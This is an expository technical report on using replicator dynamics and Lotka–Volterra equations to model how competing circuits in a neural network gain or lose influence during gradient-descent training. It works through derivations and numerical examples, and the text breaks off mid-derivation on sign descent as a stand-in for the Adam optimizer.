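# Replicator dynamics as a model of competition between circuits during neural network training

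## Circuits, training and the replicator equation

The replicator equation is a differential equation from evolutionary biology that describes how the shares of competing types in a population change when some types multiply faster than others. Biologists and game theorists have used it since the late 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have more recently applied it and its close relatives to the training of neural networks. A network in training often contains several partial solutions to the same task, for instance one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the rule behind them. One of these solutions usually ends up controlling the output. If the competition between them follows a population equation, researchers might be able to predict which solution will win and when.

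### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a small one that serves well as an example. Its input is a string of 40 digits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, always the same three, with no hint as to which. The input goes to 1,000 simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the digits and passes it on if it is positive, and the network adds up the results using a further set of weights. That makes about 42,000 weights in all, which start at random values. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, of which there were 1,000. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and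 then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With weight decay in its usual form, one step for a weight $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The term $\lambda w$ is a constant pull toward zero, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss fades away. Merrill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, and estimated the slope of the loss from 32 examples at a time, which makes the descent "stochastic", or noisy.

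The word "circuit" comes from attempts to work out what such weights compute. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features (patterns that neurons or combinations of neurons respond to) together with the weights that connect them. They traced how curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, arise from detectors for lines and simpler curves. They then used this understanding to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This report uses "circuit" a little more loosely, to mean any part of a network's computation that carries out one identifiable function and contributes to the output. The boundaries between circuits can be unclear. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so it presumably belongs to more than one circuit.

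A network can hold several solutions to one task partly because it has more neurons than the task requires. Merrill and colleagues proved that six neurons are enough to compute the product of three digits, and their network had a thousand. The output is also a sum, so separate groups of neurons can each push it toward the right answer, and gradient descent strengthens any weight that helps, whichever solution it belongs to. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a dense subnetwork spread over much of the network controlled the predictions first and did badly on new examples. Much later, a group of six or eight neurons took over and got the new examples right, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

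Large language models show something similar after training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed to Sacramento, so the two-step path did influence the answer. But their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and studying a finished model cannot show how the two paths strengthened or weakened during training.

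Circuits for the same task can cooperate. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a language model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, another determines the last digit, and the model combines the two to get the answer. A population model has to allow for this cooperation as well as for competition.

### The equation

Suppose each competitor has a size $x_i$, some positive number that measures how much it contributes to the output, and suppose it grows in proportion to that size, $dx_i/dt = f_i x_i$. Its share is $p_i = x_i / \sum_j x_j$. Differentiating this fraction gives the replicator equation:

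$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j .$$

Here $i$ labels the competitors and $t$ is time, or the number of steps in training. The fitness $f_i$ is competitor $i$'s growth rate divided by its current size, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness weighted by share. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) makes the same conversion from sizes to shares for a general growth law of this form, in which $f_i$ may depend on the sizes of all the competitors.

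If three circuits have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3, the average fitness is 1.7 and the shares change at rates of −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26. The rates sum to zero because a circuit can only gain share that others lose. The second circuit grows at first, but it will start to shrink once the spread of the third raises the average fitness above 2.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit the equation to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker and its name to a 1983 paper by Schuster and Sigmund, and note that it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. Only differences in fitness matter, because adding the same amount to every $f_i$ raises the average by that amount and doesn't affect how the shares change. Weight decay that shrank every circuit by the same percentage would therefore not, by itself, favor any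 of them. To favor some circuits, it would have to shrink others by a larger percentage or change how strongly the loss pushes on them.

The demanding assumption is that a circuit grows in proportion to its size. If a circuit gained the same amount of output at every step regardless of its size, its fitness would fall as it grew. Whether gradient descent produces proportional growth depends on how the network is built and on what one measures as size.

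### Two competitors and a constant advantage

With two competitors the equation has an exact solution. Call the newcomer's share $p$ and let its fitness exceed the incumbent's by a constant $s$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p).$$

It is easier to follow the odds, $p/(1-p)$, than the share itself. The average fitness cancels when one share is divided by another, so the ratio of any two shares grows at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness, a step that Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, write out in full. With $s$ constant, that is plain exponential growth:

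$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{st},$$

where $p_0$ is the newcomer's share at the start. It reaches one half when the odds equal 1, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

Suppose a new circuit starts with one ten-thousandth of the influence on the output ($p_0 = 0.0001$) and has an advantage of $s = 0.001$ per step. Its share reaches one half after $\ln(9{,}999)/0.001$ steps, or about 9,200.

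| Training step | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.07% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 3.9% |
| 8,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 12,000 | 94% |
| 14,000 | 99.2% |

The output would barely change for 6,000 steps before the new circuit took over, even though its advantage $s$ stayed constant. The new circuit's share $p$ grows at the rate $s\,p(1-p)$, which is about 2,500 times larger at the halfway point than at the start, because by then there is more of the new circuit to grow and still plenty of the old one to displace. If the network's answer follows whichever circuit contributes more, accuracy can jump even faster, around when the share crosses one half. With a constant advantage, the logarithm of the odds plotted against training steps is a straight line with slope $s$, so a bend in the line means that the advantage changed.

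In this formula, the sign of $s$ alone determines which circuit wins. The incumbent's head start affects only the timing, and only logarithmically. A newcomer that starts ten times rarer needs about 2,300 more steps, whereas halving $s$ doubles the wait to more than 18,000 steps. Errors in the estimated initial share therefore affect a forecast of the timing much less than errors in the estimated advantage.

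There is some reason to doubt that the advantage stays constant in real networks. Merrill and colleagues found that the neurons that ended up in the winning subnetwork had weights close in average size to those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly. With a constant growth advantage, the two groups' weights would have diverged in size from the beginning. They attribute the timing of the switch to weight decay, which takes effect once the network fits the training examples and little loss remains. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) likewise proposes that the solution that works on new examples is slower to learn but produces more output from weights of a given size. In both accounts, the competing circuits' growth rates depend on how far training has progressed.

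### Fitness that depends on the shares

The replicator equation allows for this, because each $f_i$ can depend on the current shares. The simplest version is linear, $f_i = \sum_j a_{ij} p_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the effect of competitor $j$ on the growth of competitor $i$. Hofbauer and Sigmund list the possible outcomes for two competitors. One competitor may win from any starting point, as in the example above. Otherwise there is a mixed state at which the two fitnesses are equal, and the outcome depends on whether that state attracts or repels the shares.

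A mix of competitors attracts nearby shares if each competitor does worse as it becomes more common. For example, two circuits might each handle cases the other gets wrong, so that each has fewer errors left to fix as it grows. If the first circuit's advantage is $0.001 \times (0.6 - p)$, it gains ground while its share $p$ is below 60% and loses ground above that. Training ends with a 60–40 split as long as both circuits start with a nonzero share.

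Reversing the sign, to $0.001 \times (p - 0.3)$, makes the mixed state unstable, so the shares move away from it. This could describe circuits built from several stages, where strengthening one stage helps only if the others are already strong. A circuit that starts with 25% of the influence now shrinks to nothing, while the same circuit starting with 35% takes over completely. The initial share therefore determines which circuit wins, whereas under a constant advantage it affected only how long the winner took. A model that misjudges how fitness depends on share can predict the wrong winner even if it is otherwise accurate. With three competitors, the shares can cycle indefinitely, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors. With four, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that simulations show chaos, so even a correct equation may not allow a long-range forecast.

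The equation has no way to create anything. A competitor whose share is exactly zero stays at zero, so every solution has to be present, at least in traces, from the start. Biologists get around this by adding mutation, a small flow from each type to the others. For two types with a constant advantage this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p) + \mu\,(1-2p),$$

where $\mu$ is the mutation rate in each direction. Hofbauer and Sigmund use a term of the same form, which they describe as immigration, to keep every type present. With $s = 0.001$ as before and $\mu = 0.00001$, a newcomer that starts from nothing reaches one half after about 4,600 steps. The loser, for its part, never drops out. It settles at a share of roughly $\mu/s$, here 1%, where the inflow balances the selection against it. In a network, mutation would have to stand for whatever process turns weights that serve one circuit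 into the beginnings of another.

### Lotka–Volterra equations

Ecologists usually model absolute numbers, where the replicator equation has shares. Their standard tool is the Lotka–Volterra equations,

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = y_i\Big(r_i + \sum_j c_{ij}\,y_j\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is the size of species $i$, $r_i$ is its growth rate when all sizes are small, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on it. Two species compete if each lowers the other's growth, and they are mutualists if each raises it.

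The two frameworks are mathematically equivalent in a precise sense. A replicator equation for $n$ types with linear fitness has the same paths as a Lotka–Volterra system for $n-1$ species. To see this, choose type $n$ as a yardstick and set $y_i = p_i/p_n$. The average fitness cancels, as it did for the odds, and leaves $dy_i/dt = y_i(f_i - f_n)$. Writing out the fitnesses and taking out a common factor of $p_n$ gives

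$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = p_n\, y_i\Big(r_i + \sum_{j<n} c_{ij}\,y_j\Big), \qquad r_i = a_{in}-a_{nn}, \quad c_{ij} = a_{ij}-a_{nj}.$$

This is the Lotka–Volterra form apart from the factor $p_n$. *Evolutionary Data Theory* (2026) reaches the same result in a data-science setting by first shifting the fitness table so that the yardstick's row is zero. The 60–40 example becomes a single species with growth $0.001 \times y\,(0.6 - 0.4y)$. The species levels off at $y = 1.5$, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which is a share of 60%.

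The leftover factor $p_n$ affects the timing of events. Çelik and colleagues remove it by rescaling time, so that time in the Lotka–Volterra system runs at $p_n$ times the ordinary rate. If the reference circuit is losing and its share is approaching zero, Lotka–Volterra time almost stops. In the 9,200-step example, with the incumbent as the reference, it never passes about 9,210, however long training continues. The equivalence preserves which circuit wins and which ones survive, but Lotka–Volterra times must be converted back to ordinary time.

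In the reverse direction, Hofbauer and Sigmund state that a Lotka–Volterra system for $n$ species reduces to a replicator equation for the same $n$ types if all the growth rates $r_i$ are equal, and that unequal rates generally allow richer behavior. If the rates differ, changes in the shares can also depend on the total population size, which in a network usually changes during training.

Both models also assume, in their linear form, that competitors affect each other only in pairs. Çelik and colleagues prove that species which all die out alone and all help one another can never settle into stable coexistence under pairwise Lotka–Volterra equations. They also prove that, for any growth rates and pairwise effects, adding suitable terms in which two or three species act jointly can produce a stable state with every species present. So a fitted pairwise model's prediction that some circuit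 must vanish is only as reliable as the assumption that circuits interact only in pairs.

### Fitting a curve and predicting one

A population model of training would have to predict which circuit wins, when it takes over, and whether the loser disappears or persists. Getting one of these right does not guarantee the others. If one circuit has a constant advantage, the sign of that advantage determines which circuit wins but not when it takes over. The losing circuit's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so that circuit could recover if conditions changed in its favor.

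In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) focus on how groups of weights disappear from a network. They give each group a "population mass" that multiplies its contribution, let the masses evolve by selection, and regard a group as extinct when its mass falls toward zero. Their networks, with 768 such groups, reached about 98% accuracy on a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits. Removing 35% of the groups after training lowered accuracy to 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%, so many of the removed groups were still useful. Because Shah and Khan built the selection rule into training, their results cannot settle whether ordinary gradient descent follows such a rule.

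In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and watched many internal representations of the numbers dwindle to a few. They found that a set of linear differential equations inspired by Lotka–Volterra described the observed changes well. This shows that a compact description exists, but the equations were fitted after the fact, and a fit with adjustable coefficients can match a finished run without being able to forecast the next one.

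If we define each circuit's fitness as its observed growth rate, the replicator equation holds for any positive sizes that change smoothly. It then follows from the quotient rule, so no experiment could contradict it. The equation can be tested only if the fitness comes from another source, such as a theory of the loss or measurements from earlier in training.

The worked example shows how to test the model with a prediction that could fail. A researcher who measured the newcomer's share at steps 2,000 and 4,000 would find 0.07% and 0.5%, calculate an advantage of about 0.001 per step, and predict a takeover near step 9,200, all before the newcomer had any visible effect on the output. If the takeover then came at step 9,000, that would be real evidence for the model. Fitting an S-shaped curve to all the data at step 14,000 would give a closer match but much weaker evidence, because many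 processes that don't involve selection also produce S-shaped curves.

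## When gradient descent follows a replicator equation

To test the replicator equation on a network, a researcher needs to derive fitness from the loss, not from the growth it is supposed to explain. For simple networks, the researcher can calculate how fast a circuit's contribution grows from how it depends on the weights and how gradient descent changes them. Some networks obey the replicator equation exactly. In others, rare competitors grow too slowly for the equation to hold, or large ones grow too fast. Most of the derivations below assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps.

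### A mixture of fixed behaviors

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that responds to each prompt by picking one of several fixed policies, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each response to each input. They use it to explain experiments in which reinforcement learning selects among behaviors that a language model already has. The model picks policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and the policy earns an average reward $r_i$. Training cannot alter the policies. It can only alter the probabilities, through adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ called logits:

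$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad J = \sum_i w_i r_i .$$

The first formula, softmax, keeps the probabilities positive and makes them sum to one. The second is the average reward, which training is meant to raise.

Gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises $J$ fastest for a step of given length, so its path depends on how one measures length. In 1979 Shahshahani introduced into mathematical biology a measure under which a small change in the shares has squared length $\sum_i dw_i^2/w_i$. A gain of one percentage point is then about seven times as long a step for a policy at 1% as for a policy at 50%. To find the steepest direction under this measure, maximize $\sum_i r_i\,dw_i$ over all changes that sum to zero and have a fixed length. Lagrange's method for constrained maximization gives

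$$r_i - \mu = \kappa\,\frac{dw_i}{w_i},$$

where $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are constants. So $dw_i$ is proportional to $w_i(r_i-\mu)$, and the changes sum to zero only if $\mu$ is the average reward $\bar r$. With the right unit of time,

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

This is the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* shows that Shahshahani's measure is the same as the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to express how easily two probability distributions can be told apart using data. Machine-learning researchers call steepest ascent under that metric the natural gradient, and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) identifies the natural gradient with the replicator equation.

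The identity is even simpler in terms of the logits. Barzdukas and colleagues show that under natural gradient ascent, each logit increases at a rate equal to its policy's reward, $d\eta_i/dt = r_i$. The ratio $w_i/w_j$ equals $e^{\eta_i-\eta_j}$, so it grows exponentially at the constant rate $r_i - r_j$, which is the case of a constant advantage.

The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward across the mixture, a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If one policy has 99.9% of the weight, that variance is tiny and the average reward barely rises, even if the remaining 0.1% belongs to a much better policy.

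When fitness depends on the shares, the replicator equation is a natural gradient only if the fitnesses are the slopes of a single function. For linear fitness, this requires competitor $j$ to affect $i$ exactly as $i$ affects $j$, which is not true in rock, paper, scissors. Gradient ascent on a fixed objective keeps raising that objective until it stops, so it can never return to a state it has left. A mixture trained this way therefore cannot show the cycles and chaos that the general replicator equation allows.

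### Bayes' rule as a single step

Suppose the components of the mixture are hypotheses $H_i$ that predict data, with $w_i$ as the probability of each. When an observation $E$ arrives, let the objective be the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave it, $\ln \sum_j w_j P(E\mid H_j)$. The slope of this objective with respect to $w_i$ is $P(E\mid H_i)/P(E)$, where $P(E)$ is the sum inside the logarithm, and the average slope is 1. The natural gradient is therefore $w_i\,[P(E\mid H_i)/P(E) - 1]$. A single step of size 1 gives

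$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)},$$

which is Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

Harper and, independently, Shalizi noticed in 2009 that this rule has the form of the replicator equation for separate generations, $x_i' = x_i f_i/\bar f$. The prior probability corresponds to the share before selection, the likelihood $P(E\mid H_i)$ to fitness, and $P(E)$ to average fitness. If a hypothesis starts at 1% and gives each observation twice the probability that its rival does, its odds double with each observation and reach 128 to 99 after seven, a probability of 56%. The continuous equation reproduces these numbers only if fitness is the logarithm of the likelihood. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) also gives the Bayesian interpretation as a reason to make fitness logarithmic in probabilities.

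Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. A hypothesis's fitness changes from one observation to the next but doesn't depend on how common the hypothesis is. Under conditions stated in the paper, the weight ends up on the hypotheses closest to the true source of the data, even if every hypothesis is wrong.

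*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses that Bayesian updating is only one of many processes with replicator form, so having that form does not make a process Bayesian. In the general equation, fitness can depend on all the shares, whereas a likelihood cannot depend on them. The equation also stops matching Bayesian updating when mutation is added. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), Akyıldız relates the equation with mutation to a different kind of statistical model, in which the hidden truth can change between observations. So even if a network's circuits follow a replicator equation, training may not weigh them by the evidence for each. Their fitness might reflect only how quickly each one learns.

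### Ordinary gradient ascent on the same mixture

Most training doesn't use the natural gradient. It uses the ordinary one, which measures a step by the plain change in the adjustable numbers. Changing $\eta_i$ raises $w_i$ at the rate $w_i(1-w_i)$ and lowers every other $w_j$ at the rate $w_i w_j$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Barzdukas and colleagues point out that this equation resembles the replicator equation but is not the same. The right-hand sides match, but the left-hand side has the logit, which already represents the logarithm of a share, where the replicator equation has the share itself. A policy that the model picks 1% of the time has little effect on the average reward, so its logit changes slowly, however good the policy is.

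Take two policies with rewards 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the share of the better one. Its logit rises at the rate $p(1-p)$ and the other's falls at the same rate, so the logarithm of the odds grows at $2p(1-p)$, where the replicator equation has a constant 1. In terms of the share, $dp/dt = 2p^2(1-p)^2$. Integrating from the initial share $p_0$ to one half gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

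| Starting share | Time to one half, replicator equation | Time to one half, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

A larger learning rate would shrink all the times in the last column by the same factor, so comparing 4.6 with 54 means little by itself. But the learning rate doesn't change the pattern down the column. Starting ten times rarer adds 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation, whereas under the ordinary gradient it multiplies the time by nearly ten once the share is small. Forecasts are therefore much more sensitive to errors in the initial share under the ordinary gradient.

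With three policies, the best one can even lose share at first under the ordinary gradient. Suppose the shares are 1%, 69% and 30%, and the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. Under the replicator equation, the best policy's share grows at 37% per unit of time. Under the ordinary gradient, it shrinks at about 7% per unit of time, because the best policy's logit barely moves while the second policy's logit climbs fast. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies with less than the highest reward eventually vanish, so the decline is temporary, but a researcher who extrapolated from early measurements would predict that the wrong policy would win.

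Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the shares of two policies tied for the highest reward never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of the more common policy's share to the other's grows as long as some worse policy remains in the mixture. Their proof uses the reciprocals $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$. For two policies with the same reward, the difference between their reciprocals stays constant. If that reward is the highest, it exceeds the average, so both reciprocals fall and the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises.

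For example, suppose two policies with reward 1 start with 2% and 1% of the weight, and a policy with reward 0 has the other 97%. By the time the two good policies together have half the weight, the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1. When the bad policy is down to 1%, the ratio is about 50:1.

Barzdukas and colleagues do not determine the long-run outcome, but it follows from a conserved quantity. The rates $w_i(r_i-\bar r)$ sum to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant, and so is the product of all the $v_i$. The reciprocals $1/v_i$ of the losing policies grow without limit, so at least one reciprocal among the best policies must go to zero to keep the product constant. The differences between the best policies' reciprocals are constant, so only the smallest can go to zero. Initial frequency alone therefore determines which of the best policies takes over completely,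 and it is the one that started out most common.

### Strengths that are squares or products

Ordinary gradient descent does produce proportional growth when a circuit's strength is the square of a weight. Let $a = u^2$ be the strength and $L$ the loss. The chain rule gives $du/dt = -2u\,dL/da$, and since $da/dt = 2u\,du/dt$,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -4a\,\frac{dL}{da}.$$

The factor $u$ enters twice because a larger weight has a larger gradient and because moving a larger weight changes its square by more. If each circuit's strength is a squared weight, $a_i = u_i^2$, then its fitness is $-4\,\partial L/\partial a_i$, and the shares $a_i/\sum_j a_j$ obey the replicator equation. This fitness is calculated from the loss alone, so measurements of growth could contradict it.

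Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, treat the square as one example of a general translation between learning rules, and trace this case back to work by Akin in 1979. They also show that when the strengths are constrained to sum to one, gradient descent on the weights, projected to respect that constraint, gives the replicator equation directly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) widens the class further by giving a condition under which gradient flow on one set of weights is equivalent to a "mirror flow" on the strengths. In a mirror flow, the gradient of the loss sets the rate of change of a transformed version of each strength, which for squares is the logarithm. Whether training has replicator form therefore depends on how the weights combine, and may differ between two networks that can compute exactly the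 same functions.

Networks contain few literal squares but many products. A path through one hidden neuron has strength $a = uv$, where $u$ is the weight going in and $v$ the weight going out. Write $g = -dL/da$ for the push, the amount by which the loss falls per unit of added strength. Then $du/dt = gv$ and $dv/dt = gu$, so the difference $\delta = u^2 - v^2$ never changes, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g\,(u^2+v^2) = g\sqrt{4a^2+\delta^2}.$$

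If the two weights are equal, this is $2ag$, so growth is proportional. (The square had a 4 because a single weight received both pushes.) If they are unequal, a weak path at first grows at the rate $g\,|\delta|$ whatever its strength, and its growth becomes proportional once $a$ is well above $|\delta|$. Such a path can also grow from exactly zero strength if one of its weights is nonzero, which a competitor in the replicator equation cannot do.

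Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for a two-layer linear network, one whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. They assumed uncorrelated inputs, and they split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength $s$ in the data. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode learns separately. With equal weights in the two layers, the strength $a$ that the network has given to a mode follows

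$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate and $a_0$ the initial strength. The learned fraction $p = a/s$ obeys $dp/dt = (2s/\tau)\,p(1-p)$. This is the equation for a newcomer with a constant advantage of $2s/\tau$, and it has the same S-shaped solution. Strong patterns come first. With $\tau = 1{,}000$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode with $s=3$ is half learned after about 1,330 passes through the data, and a mode with $s=1$ after about 3,450.

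Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of networks learning a task that had 32 input patterns and a tree-like structure. The simulations started from small random weights, which don't satisfy the alignment assumption. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well, even for a network with nonlinear neurons, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

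The modes in this solution grow independently, but their shares of the total change as if they were competing. In the example, the two modes begin with equal strength. One has 98% of the total at pass 2,000 but ends with 75%. From the shares alone, it would look as if that mode had nearly wiped out the other and then lost ground to it.

### Two circuits with one target

Competition appears when two circuits reduce the same error. Let the output be $y = k_1a_1 + k_2a_2$, where $k_i$ is the amount of output per unit of strength, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$. If each strength is a product of two equal weights,

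$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2k_i\,(s-y)\,a_i .$$

The fitness of each circuit is $2k_i$ times the remaining error. Early in training the error stays close to $s$, so the second circuit has a nearly constant advantage of about $2(k_2-k_1)s$. This advantage shrinks with the error and reaches zero when the network fits its data. Selection then stops, and the losing circuit stays at the strength it has at that point.

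The circuits' final shares of the output depend on how small they were initially. If $k_2$ is 1.5 times $k_1$ and each circuit initially supplies a thousandth of the target, the better circuit supplies 91% of the output when the error reaches zero. If each initially supplies a millionth, the better one ends with 99%, because both have to grow further to fit the data and selection has longer to act. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) derives the relation behind these numbers for two components of a matrix that fit a single measurement. One component's size is proportional to a fixed power of the other's, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the pushes.

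With weight decay, the worse circuit keeps shrinking for as long as training continues. Decaying both circuits by the same percentage doesn't directly change their shares, but it keeps the error from reaching zero, because without some remaining error nothing would offset the decay. The error settles at the level where the better circuit's growth equals its decay, and at that level the worse circuit decays faster than it grows. With a decay strength of $\lambda$ and the numbers above, the worse circuit shrinks at a rate of $2\lambda/3$.

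### More than two factors

A circuit that passes through several layers has a strength that is a product of several weights. Let there be $L$ of them (from here on $L$ is this number and not the loss), all equal to $w$, so that $a = w^L$. Each weight moves at the rate $g\,w^{L-1}$, and each contributes $w^{L-1}$ times its own movement to the change in $a$. Adding up the $L$ contributions gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = L\,w^{2L-2}\,g = L\,a^{2-2/L}\,g .$$

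Saxe and colleagues found this exponent for deep linear networks with aligned weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* proves it more generally for the component strengths of a product of matrices. The proof assumes only that neighboring layers start out balanced, which is approximately true when all weights start near zero.

Dividing by $a$ gives a fitness of $L\,a^{1-2/L}\,g$. It falls with size for one factor, is independent of size for two, and rises with size for three or more. Only two factors give the replicator equation with a fitness that a circuit's own size does not enter directly. To see the effect, let two competitors feel the same push and start at 0.002 and 0.001. Writing $G$ for the push accumulated over time, the solutions are $a = a_0 + G$ for one factor, $a = a_0e^{2G}$ for two, and for three or more

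$$a^{-(1-2/L)} = a_0^{-(1-2/L)} - (L-2)\,G .$$

| Number of factors | Growth proportional to | Smaller competitor when the larger reaches 1 | Ratio (initially 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| 2 | $a$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | $a^{4/3}$ | 0.035 | 29 |
| 4 | $a^{3/2}$ | 0.0095 | 105 |

With one factor, the larger competitor's head start becomes negligible. With two, it stays the same, and with three or more it keeps growing, even though both competitors are pushed equally.

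Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described these regimes in research on the origin of life, where they classified replicating molecules by the exponent in their growth law. When the exponent is below 1, growth is sub-exponential and different types tend to coexist. At 1, growth is exponential and the fittest type wins. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and whichever type is common first tends to exclude the rest, including fitter newcomers. Circuits with two factors belong to the exponential class, and circuits with three or more belong to the hyperbolic one. A single weight has exponent 0, so its size has no effect on its growth and it doesn't replicate in the biologists' sense.

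Under a constant push, hyperbolic growth would reach infinity in a finite time. In real training the push fades as the error shrinks, so this doesn't happen, but the blow-up time is still useful for comparing competitors. With three factors it is proportional to $1/(g\,a_0^{1/3})$, so a circuit with a tenfold head start beats a rival unless the rival's push is more than 2.15 times as strong (the cube root of ten). With four factors, the rival needs more than 3.16 times the push. With two factors, any advantage in push is enough for the rival to win, provided the error lasts long enough for the advantage to take effect. Modular addition, where three factors multiply, provides a test of this in trained networks.

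Weight decay makes the head start matter more. If each weight decays at rate $\lambda$, the fitness of a circuit with three equal factors is $3(w g-\lambda)$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds $\lambda/g$. A circuit below that threshold shrinks to zero even though strengthening it would lower the loss. Two-factor circuits have no size threshold and grow whenever $g$ exceeds $\lambda$.

Experiments on linear networks agree with the growth law. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* reports training such networks to fill in missing table entries, including those in a random 100-by-100 table with 2,000 known entries and a table of film ratings. With more factors, the components stayed small for longer and then rose faster, and fewer of them ended up large. Starting from smaller weights pushed the two-factor networks further toward solutions with few strong components, as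 one would expect if smaller starts give selection longer to act. With three factors, smaller starting weights made no visible difference.

### Finite steps, noise and Adam

Actual training takes steps of finite size. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) shows that gradient descent on squared weights matches exact multiplicative growth only in the limit of tiny steps, and falls short of it otherwise. With learning rate $\eta$, one step takes the weight from $u$ to $u(1+2\eta g)$, so the strength is multiplied by $(1+2\eta g)^2$, where the continuous formula has $e^{4\eta g}$. Growth is about 0.5% slower than the formula gives if $2\eta g$ is 0.01, and about 5% slower if it is 0.1. The multiplier still doesn't depend on $a$, so growth remains proportional to $a$ and only the fitness needs correcting. Amid and Warmuth list the general question of when stepwise versions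 of such rules stay close to the continuous ones as an open problem.

Noise matters more, because it makes the push vary from step to step. Multiplicative growth depends on the product of the multipliers, and variation lowers a product even if the average stays the same. If one circuit's weight grows by 1% at every step and another's alternates between growing by 21% and shrinking by 19%, both average 1% growth per step, but after two steps the first has grown by 2.01% and the second has shrunk by 1.99%. The same effect occurs in biological populations whose environment fluctuates. For circuits whose strength is a square, noisy training therefore favors a push that is consistent across batches over an erratic one with the same average strength.

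Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, is less disruptive in the two-factor case. As long as the push is constant, the update is still linear in the weights, so after a short transition, growth is again proportional to size, but at a different rate. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) report in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that researchers have extended the theory of mirror flows to momentum, noise and large learning rates.

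Their own subject is Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. This removes much of the difference between large and small gradients. They therefore study sign descent as a stand-in, in which every weight moves at the same speed and the gradient determines only the direction. For $L$ equal factors, their equations give

$$\frac{da}{dt} = L\,a^{1-1/L}$$

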